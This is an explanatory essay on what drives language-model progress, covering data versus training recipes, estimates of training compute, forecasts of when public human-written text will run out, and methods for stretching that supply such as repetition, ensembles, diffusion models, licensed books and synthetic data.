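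Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Comparing losses on one fixed text would have been unfair, because they had trained the models on different datasets. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the change in recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. The difference looks smaller when counted in doublings of efficiency. Data gave about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so data contributed roughly two-thirds of the progress.

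A simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that new data helps about as much with old recipes as with new ones. For example, if better data raised the score by six points with the 2019 recipe, it would raise it by about six points with the 2025 recipe too. The remaining 12% could include both real interactions and noise. So at this scale, we can separate the contributions of data and recipes without much trouble, unlike those of pretraining and reinforcement learning in the whole system.

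### Why the result may not hold for large models

Patel and Han think work on models did matter, mainly because it made much larger runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. Much research on models has aimed to solve these problems, which may never arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. FlashAttention, for instance, makes attention faster without reducing the number of FLOP, so its benefit doesn't show up in a comparison based on compute.

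They also suspect that better data helps small models more than large ones. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can take in far more text and still learn the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of large models would have to repeat it many times.

The benchmarks may also overstate the contribution of data. Developers who choose training text by its effect on performance usually measure that effect with tests like those in OLMES, so newer datasets could raise these scores more than they improve the model's general ability. Harder tests of mathematics or programming might give a different ratio, but models this small would fail most of them.

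Gundlach and colleagues give most of the credit to the Transformer, the largest gain in the table above. The experiment leaves that gain out because it compares models from 2019 onwards, and GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The 2022 correction makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both findings could therefore hold, with algorithms mattering most over the whole decade and data mattering more among small Transformers after 2019.

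### Smaller training runs than outsiders expected

Neither study covers the leading companies' private methods. The best recent evidence on those comes from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms rather than just more compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he later clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

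OpenAI's training runs also grew more slowly after GPT-4 than they had from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the earlier trend but used less, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer.

We can roughly estimate how much training compute grew at Anthropic. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement recorded by Willison (2025). A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour would deliver 10²⁶ FLOP for about $140 million. At that price, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 2026 model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP used about five times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If compute efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, it improved about fifteenfold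 in the eighteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better methods would then have contributed more than extra compute, but not overwhelmingly more.

This applies only to models below the limit. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't mean all, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks that was too high. He also suggests that one later Opus model may have learned partly from the base model behind Mythos. If so, it benefited from compute that might not be counted as part of its own training run.

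Anthropic uses much more compute than this figure covers. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $140 million training run would be about 1.4% of that. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving users, but 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. More compute can therefore lead to better algorithms and better data even when the final training run hardly grows.

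McCandlish's statement weakens the case that ever larger training runs explain the gains of 2026. It doesn't show whether better algorithms or better data explain them instead, because a company may well count better filtering or synthetic text as an algorithmic improvement.

### What happens if the supply of text stops growing

A fixed supply of human text looks more worrying if better data drove most of the gains. Patel and Han write that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, because selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only so far. They stress that they did not test synthetic data and have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

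However, their experiment mostly measured the effect of the text's quality, not its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply. The later datasets probably helped because they contained better text, and their size mattered mainly because it gave developers more to choose from. Developers can keep improving their selection after the supply stops growing. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated AI researchers could speed up this work, since they could run experiments on the effect of different data by themselves.

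But selection gets harder as models grow. Suppose developers have a fixed pool of 100 trillion tokens. The small run can use the best 0.006% of it. By the same rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 18% of the pool, and an overtrained model needs even more. Developers of these larger models have to include text they could leave out of the small run, so they probably can't get a twelvefold gain from better selection unless they repeat the best text or add to it.

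Repeating the experiment at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, with every dataset drawn from the same fixed pool, would show how quickly this limit takes effect. If the gain from selection stayed near twelvefold, developers could keep improving their models for some time without new human text. If it shrank steadily, the amount of human text remaining would matter much more.

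## When human-written text would run out

Selecting better text helps only while there is plenty to select from. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text. They expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

### Measuring the stock

The team first estimated the number of web pages in Google's search index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each one appears in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one in 1,000 sampled pages and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from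 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. For comparison, Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, has 75 billion unique addresses.

The index contains an estimated 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 per page. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one survey found that only 20% of the whole web is. If the survey is right, the team's estimate is too low by a factor of 2.25. It could also be too high by a factor of about two, because Google's ordinary search page shows only about half as many results as the programming interface the team used.

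The team then adjusted for quality and repetition, because developers throw away most of the text they collect but can train on the rest more than once. Epoch AI, where the team worked, says that repetition multiplies the stock by two to five. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Dividing 300 trillion by two to five gives 60 to 150 trillion different tokens, which implies that between 12% and 29% of the raw text is good enough to use.

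The stock of human-written text changes over time, but nobody knows how fast. The size of Google's index has shown no clear trend over the past decade, even though more people use the internet every year. One possible reason is that new pages roughly replace lost ones, since 2% to 16% of links break each year by most estimates. Another is that Google limits the size of its index. The team still expected the stock to grow somewhat, to around 400 trillion effective tokens by 2028.

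### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

An earlier forecast by mostly the same researchers put the date much sooner. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Epoch's median date was mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate, and early 2024 if they grew with the available compute.

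In 2022 the group counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, professional editing or upvotes from readers. Based on existing training sets, they assumed that books, scientific papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a good one. Since such text is scarce, this limited the high-quality total to about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. They expected the rest of the web's text, which they classed as low-quality, to run out between 2030 and 2050.

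The group forecast demand about right but underestimated supply. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the group's estimate of the entire high-quality stock. Later research showed that carefully filtered ordinary web text can train better models than curated collections do. According to Epoch AI, this finding raised the estimate about fivefold, and the finding that models can learn from several passes through the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, the two changes give 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new figure.

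A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock therefore moved the date by only about four years, because demand grows exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, says that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, thirty times as much text lasts 3.7 years longer. An error of a factor of three in the current estimate would move the date by just over a year, so the date is less uncertain than the size of the stock.

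The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also mentions projections that human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. These projections probably come from the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Text that developers may not use

The estimate starts from pages that Google can search, but developers may not be able to train on all of them. A website can allow Google's search crawler and block AI companies' crawlers. Blocking mostly affects new pages, because archives such as Common Crawl already hold copies of many old ones. Copyright lawsuits can affect the old copies too. If a court rules that training on a work requires permission, developers have to license the work or leave it out. Developers that can pay for licenses would then have more usable text than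 those that can't.

The effect depends on which pages become unavailable. Suppose a fifth of the web is good enough for training and a tenth is closed to AI developers. Developers lose a tenth of the usable text if the closed pages are typical, but half if all of those pages are good enough for training. Publishers and professional writers have the most reason to charge for their work, so the share of usable text lost is probably greater than the share of pages closed.

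Even so, restrictions would have to be sweeping to change the date much. With demand growing 2.5-fold a year, losing half of the stock would make developers run out about nine months sooner, and losing 60% would make them run out a year sooner. Restrictions could do more harm in particular subjects. If newspapers withdrew their articles, for example, developers could not replace recent reporting with more text from elsewhere on the web.

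### Projecting demand

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two methods with equal weight. One extended the historical growth of datasets. The other started from a forecast of training compute and worked out how much text a run of that size would need. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and putting this into the formula for pretraining compute gives

D = √(C·r/6)

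They set r to 20, following the scaling law of 2022. The table also shows what happens with higher ratios, in trillions of tokens:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | r = 20 | r = 100 | r = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 41 | 183 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 91 | 408 |
| 10²⁷ | 58 | 129 | 577 |
| 10²⁸ | 183 | 408 | 1,826 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 | 913 | 4,082 |

A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would use the entire expected stock of 400 trillion tokens at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that growth continues from Grok 4's launch in July 2025, the largest run will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, in line with the forecast.

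There are two reasons to think this date is too early. First, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, when the trend implied a run five times as large. Second, part of the compute now goes to reinforcement learning, which needs hardly any human-written text. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, as xAI's launch chart suggests, its pretraining needed about 30% less text than the formula gives for its total compute.

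### How overtraining moves the date

Overtraining would use up the text sooner. A model trained with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with fivefold overtraining, the text would run out a year earlier, in 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, it would have run out in 2025.

To estimate how much overtraining is profitable, the team modelled a company that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers. Customers buy more when the model is better and when it is cheaper. If price matters little to them, the company does best with a ratio close to 20 training tokens per parameter. If they buy much more when the price falls, a smaller model trained on more text is more profitable, and under some assumptions the best ratio is a hundred times higher.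 Under the corrected scaling law, raising the ratio from 20 to 2,000 in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP makes the model ten times smaller and increases its loss by about 0.024.

The team considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable guess for the largest models, because they are the most expensive to overtrain. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 nearly a hundredfold, but the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold.

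### Models that use only some of their parameters

Mixtures of experts complicate the calculation because they have two parameter counts, total and active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter, which looks like extreme overtraining. Measured against all the parameters, it is about 21 tokens each, close to the 2022 rule of about 20.

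Because the model had so few active parameters, this run took only about 10²⁵ FLOP. An ordinary model trained with the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter would have needed about 6 trillion tokens. If developers kept DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters in larger runs, a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 300 trillion tokens. An ordinary model with 20 tokens per parameter would need 34 times as much compute to use that many. At DeepSeek's ratio, even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit that McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models of 2026, would use about 106 trillion tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its models have a similar ratio.

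This shift toward sparse models is the best reason to think exhaustion could come earlier than 2028. But DeepSeek may have used so much text simply because it was available. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to ordinary models, so it doesn't show which ratio is best for a mixture of experts. If text became scarce, developers could activate more of the parameters for each token and train on less text, though this would take more compute.

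### Datasets in 2025 and 2026

Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists the training data of many open-weight models, including the five 2025 models in this table. The 2026 figures come from DeepSeek and from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026).

| Model | Date | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,636 | 153 |
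| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 23 trillion | 719 | 65 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 17 trillion | 1,308 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,462 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | over 20 trillion | over 6,600 | over 660 |

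Two other models from 2026 are in the same range. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026) describes training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, for a total of about 30 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion with other tokenizers, which cut text into shorter pieces. About 70% of that text came from Nemotron, a family of public datasets, so a new model doesn't necessarily use much text that earlier models didn't.

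These datasets have stopped growing as fast as the forecast assumed. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the forecast's rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would have grown to about 38 trillion by April 2025, and Qwen3 nearly matched it a month later with 36 trillion. By mid-2026 the same trend would have reached about 110 trillion, but DeepSeek's largest model used only 33 trillion. The leading American companies don't publish their token counts, so their datasets could be much larger.

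If training datasets started growing 2.5-fold a year again in mid-2026, from 36 trillion tokens, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in late 2028. At 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in 2031. The public figures therefore suggest that developers of open models will not run out of human-written text before the second half of the forecast range. A closed company could still run out near the start of the range if it trains very large sparse models on as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek does.

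Comparing these datasets with the effective stock makes the remaining supply look larger than it is, because the effective stock counts repeated use of the same text. Thirty-six trillion tokens is 12% of the effective stock of 300 trillion, but 24% to 60% of the 60 to 150 trillion different tokens on which that estimate is based. DeepSeek says that its corpus contains more than 32 trillion tokens, so its largest run made about one pass through the data and repeated little of it. These percentages are rough because the datasets also include code, text written by models and material from outside the searchable web.

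The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. A 125-fold increase over Grok 4 would mean a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need roughly 460 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the estimated stock of human-written text but well within the estimate's margin of error. At DeepSeek-V4's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would need about 2,600 trillion, far more than the upper end of the estimate. The claim about data therefore holds only if developers use much less text per active parameter than DeepSeek did. The report describes the availability of training data after 2030 as unclear, and lists data supply among the bottlenecks in a scenario where progress slows.

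### Why a fixed stock leads to a plateau

Reaching the end of the stock would not stop progress at once. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the data penalty in the scaling law is 0.032 at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. At 300 trillion tokens, it is

2085.43 / (300 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.011

With the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the loss therefore stays above E + 0.011, however large the model is. The next table shows how far the loss stays above E as compute increases, both with this fixed amount of text and with unlimited text. It starts from a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would have 20 tokens per parameter and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

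| Compute | Above E with 300 trillion tokens | Above E with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 10 times as much | 0.0162 | 0.0154 |
| 100 times as much | 0.0131 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.0117 | 0.0068 |
| No limit | 0.0106 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute works almost as well with fixed text as with unlimited text. After that, the gap widens quickly. Villalobos and colleagues found that even an infinitely large model trained on the fixed stock would do only about as well as a run with unlimited text and a hundred times the starting compute. They estimated that larger models could sustain progress for another three to six years, at a decreasing rate, before it plateaus.

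These numbers depend on extrapolating the law to 300 trillion tokens, 600 times the maximum of 500 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on. The original constants, before rounding, would give data penalties of about 0.07 and 0.03 instead of 0.032 and 0.011. The corrected value of E has a standard error of 0.03, larger than the 0.021 improvement from increasing the text from 15 to 300 trillion tokens. The form of the equation implies a plateau, but the plateau's height and the time needed to reach it are much less certain.

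The law does not account for repeated text. This matters here too, because the 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, which may teach a model less than the same amount of new text would. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) both criticise the law for this omission.

The law also holds the quality of the text and the training method constant, and improving either could lower the plateau itself.

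## Reusing human text and finding more of it

The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already assumes that developers will train on the same text several times, so its size depends on how much a model gains from each additional pass. Developers might find training methods that get more out of repeated text, or add human data from outside the public web.

### What each further pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. A model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. To describe the pattern, they replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law of 2022 with an effective number:

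D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a decay constant, which they estimated at about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains the formula as an approximation to a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. With a constant of 15, that fraction is 15/16, so the passes are worth 1 + 15/16 + (15/16)² and so on, and the total never exceeds 16 times the value of the first pass.

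Lovelace and colleagues later refitted the constant to their own runs and got 7.8 with ordinary settings and 14 with strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The table shows how many passes through new text the repeated passes are worth under each constant:

| Passes | R* = 15 | R* = 7.8 | R* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
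| 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| No limit | 16 | 8.8 | 15 |

The formula has a worse problem than an uncertain constant. Under it, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually start memorising the text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but did not model it. Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token in full and add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

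P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is about 0.023 with ordinary weight decay. Three repetitions then cost 0.07 with one unique token per parameter, but only about 0.003 with twenty. A fuller version of this law also gives different advice. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law recommends 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the newer one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and theirs had a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3.

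Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much new text would give the same loss. In all their main experiments, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a pass over new text. The value of later passes depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, eight passes were worth about 5.5 passes over new text, but at 5 tokens per parameter they did no better than a single pass. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. The 2023 formula predicts that this takes about 25 passes.

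These results are probably a little too pessimistic, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. They are also fairly encouraging for the overtrained models that companies prefer, which are trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan et al. (2026) reach the compatible theoretical conclusion that the number of nearly lossless passes over a dataset depends on its size. But the largest model in Chai and Xiong's main experiments had 361 million parameters, and it is unclear whether total or active parameters would matter for a mixture-of-experts model.

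How much repetition helps also depends on the kind of text. In one test, twelve passes through web pages still beat one pass, while twelve passes through code were clearly worse than one. Developers can repeat a small, valuable collection more times if they mix it with other text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a 2026 study from Apple, found that such collections could be reused 15 to 20 times.

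Fine-tuning on chains of thought tolerates the most repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that made 128 passes over 400 examples beat one that made a single pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on AIME and GPQA. This is encouraging for reasoning, but the model had already learnt its mathematics and science in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that 400 documents could replace 51,200 at that stage.

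### Trading compute for text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was the best result they could get by repeating the text and using larger models at ordinary settings, so their gains are in addition to those from repetition.

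Their first change was to raise weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models, which had previously begun to overfit, then kept improving. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times as much text. For an ensemble of five models of the same size, the factor was 3.75. The often-quoted factor of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

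Running five or eight models for every answer would take a lot of compute, so the team had an ensemble of eight generate text and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run.

They also tested the approach on mathematics, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure is generous, because the model trained on more text used the original training settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The test still shows that the approach can save data on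 reasoning problems.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the computation needed for ensembles by saving many versions of a model during one long run and training each version partly to match the one before. They report a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency with 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total. Their baseline is weaker than Kim and colleagues', since an ordinary ensemble of eight models gains about 10-fold over it. The more useful result is that q0 matched that ensemble with 56 passes instead of 256.

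### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, instead of predicting the next one. Since training hides different tokens each time, one passage provides many different exercises. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that such models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and training continues for long enough. In their largest comparison, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its ordinary counterpart on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes over the data.

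*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the input or network during training. Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to ordinary models and found that it narrowed the gap without closing it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that randomly hiding input tokens helps an ordinary model about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Developers can therefore get at least part of the benefit without switching to diffusion. This benefit overlaps with what Kim and colleagues gain from weight decay, so we shouldn't multiply the two.

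### Filter hard and repeat, or keep everything

Developers discard most of the web before training, but they could keep more of it and repeat it less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared the two approaches on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The strictest of their five filters left 2.1% of the sample, or 14 million tokens. Small models did best on filtered text however long they were trained, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole unfiltered sample when trained for long enough.

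Larger models even benefited from some deliberately damaged text. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better when the team added documents with shuffled words to its training data, probably because the documents still showed which words occur together. False statements that look like good text should be more harmful, but a small check of Common Crawl found few passages that contradicted correct answers to exam questions.

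Earlier work seems to point the other way. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which argues for strict filtering of German text, cites a finding that up to ten passes through filtered text can beat one pass through a collection ten times as large. The two results are compatible, because filtering saves compute but discards usable text, so its value depends on which is scarcer. Developers can also keep the poorer text and label its quality. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained this way did better than models trained with the poorer text removed, and the advantage grew with compute.

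Mohri and colleagues project that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a moderately filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. The projection extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and the team measured loss, not reasoning.

### Books and licensed archives

AI companies are already buying printed books in bulk, cutting off the spines and scanning the pages. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), drawing on an investigation by 404 Media, describes orders of 1,000 to a million books through ISBNdb, a book database with more than 111 million titles. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year. Books printed before 2022 are attractive because they contain no text from modern chatbots.

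If an average book holds 100,000 tokens, all 111 million titles would come to about 11 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Two million scanned books would add only 0.2 trillion. The true total could be lower, because a catalogue like this lists different editions of the same work separately.

Buying books is legally safer than pirating them. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's scanning of lawfully bought books was fair use, but the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies. Publishers can also sell licences. One publishing executive described offers of about $10 a book for permanent training rights, which he considered far too low. At that price a trillion tokens would cost $100 million, about 1% of Anthropic's estimated quarterly spending on compute, so companies could afford to pay much more.

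The size of newspaper and journal archives is harder to estimate. A newspaper that printed 200 articles of 1,000 tokens every day for a century would have produced about 7 billion tokens, so a thousand such archives would hold about 7 trillion, though some of that text is already online. An existing licence may not cover training. In July 2026 several publishers sued Google, alleging that it had trained Gemini on books they had licensed to it for more limited purposes.

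The evidence that books improve reasoning is weak. Books contain longer arguments than most web pages, but the bulk buyers showed no preference for any subject or type of book, which suggests they mainly wanted clean text.

### Private messages, images, audio and video

Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their estimate because using them would raise legal problems and they are split among rival companies. A service that received a billion private messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each, would collect about 18 trillion tokens a year. Much of this text would be short and repetitive, but conversations in which users correct a model's work could be valuable for training it to reason.

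Villalobos and colleagues count each image or second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, an hour of video is 108,000 tokens, about as many as a book, and a billion hours is 108 trillion. But the rate is only a convention for comparing sizes and doesn't measure how much algebra a model can learn from a second of video. The speech in videos is easier to use. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech transcribes to about 11,000 tokens, so a billion hours of continuous speech would add about 11 trillion.

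Code is the only substitute for prose that has been well tested in a controlled experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python and found that models did no worse on tasks in ordinary language. Scores on one reasoning task jumped as soon as they added any code, perhaps because programs teach a model to keep track of changing quantities. But developers already train on large amounts of code, so they already have much of this gain. For video to be a substitute too, comparable tests would have to show that it improves reasoning in text as well as understanding of video.

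### How far the stock could stretch

The factors in this table apply to the existing estimate. The factor for books compares 11 trillion tokens with the 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens that estimate is based on.

| Method | Possible factor | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|
| More repetition at ordinary settings | about 1 | The estimate already counts most of the gain |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 2.1 to 3.75 | Kim and colleagues measured it on 200 million tokens |
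| All catalogued books | 1.07 to 1.18 | The average length and the overlap between editions are guesses |
| Keeping text that filters remove | 3.4 to 8.5 in tokens, far less in value | It pays only at around 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Private data, images and video | unknown | The benefit to reasoning in text is unproven |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives a factor of about 2.2 to 4.4. This would postpone data exhaustion by 10 to 20 months if training sets grew 2.5-fold a year, or by two to four years if they grew 1.5-fold a year.

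The range is based on the assumption that the savings hold for datasets hundreds of thousands of times larger. Encouragingly, Kim and colleagues found similar savings at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the web is far larger than that.

Compute is the bigger obstacle. The ensemble of five models took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one pass through the same text at 20 tokens per parameter, and the single large model took about 1,000 times as much. For 100 trillion different tokens, one such pass takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same multiples would require 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. By some forecasts, roughly 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP could be possible by 2030, far less than that. Before then, savings of less than a factor of two are more realistic, unless researchers find ways to get the same savings with much less compute.

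## Synthetic data and the risk of model collapse

Ensembles and repeated passes get more out of existing text, but they take a lot of compute. Developers can also have models write new training text. This synthetic data can make the next model better or worse, depending largely on whether it includes information from a source other than the model that wrote it.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

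One kind of synthetic data is human text that a model has rewritten. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite some Common Crawl pages in clear, well-organised English in the style of Wikipedia, and others as questions and answers. A rambling forum thread about a leaking boiler might become a short article on boiler valves. The facts still come from the people who wrote the thread. Rewriting makes the text easier to learn from, but the model sometimes introduces mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that converts pretraining documents into synthetic training sets, and applies it to mathematical reasoning.

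In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes text and another model (the student) learns from it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), the student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. DeepSeek, for example, trained six small models on R1's solutions. Kang and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from random web keywords. The model had no source page to work from, so the chapters could contain only what it had already learnt. This may be new to the student, but a company can't use distillation alone to produce a model that knows more than its best existing one.

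The third kind is solutions that a checker has accepted. The process resembles RLVR, except that developers save the accepted solutions as ordinary text and can train any model on them. As with AlphaProof's proofs, the new information comes from the checker.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong solutions can still be useful, but much less so on hard problems. This table assumes that it accepts every correct solution:

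| Wrong solutions accepted | Correct share of the data if the model is right 20% of the time | Correct share if it is right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All (no checking) | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 45% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 91% |

With a 5% error rate, the checker produces mostly correct data on easier problems but mostly wrong data on harder ones, so developers need better checkers as the problems get harder.

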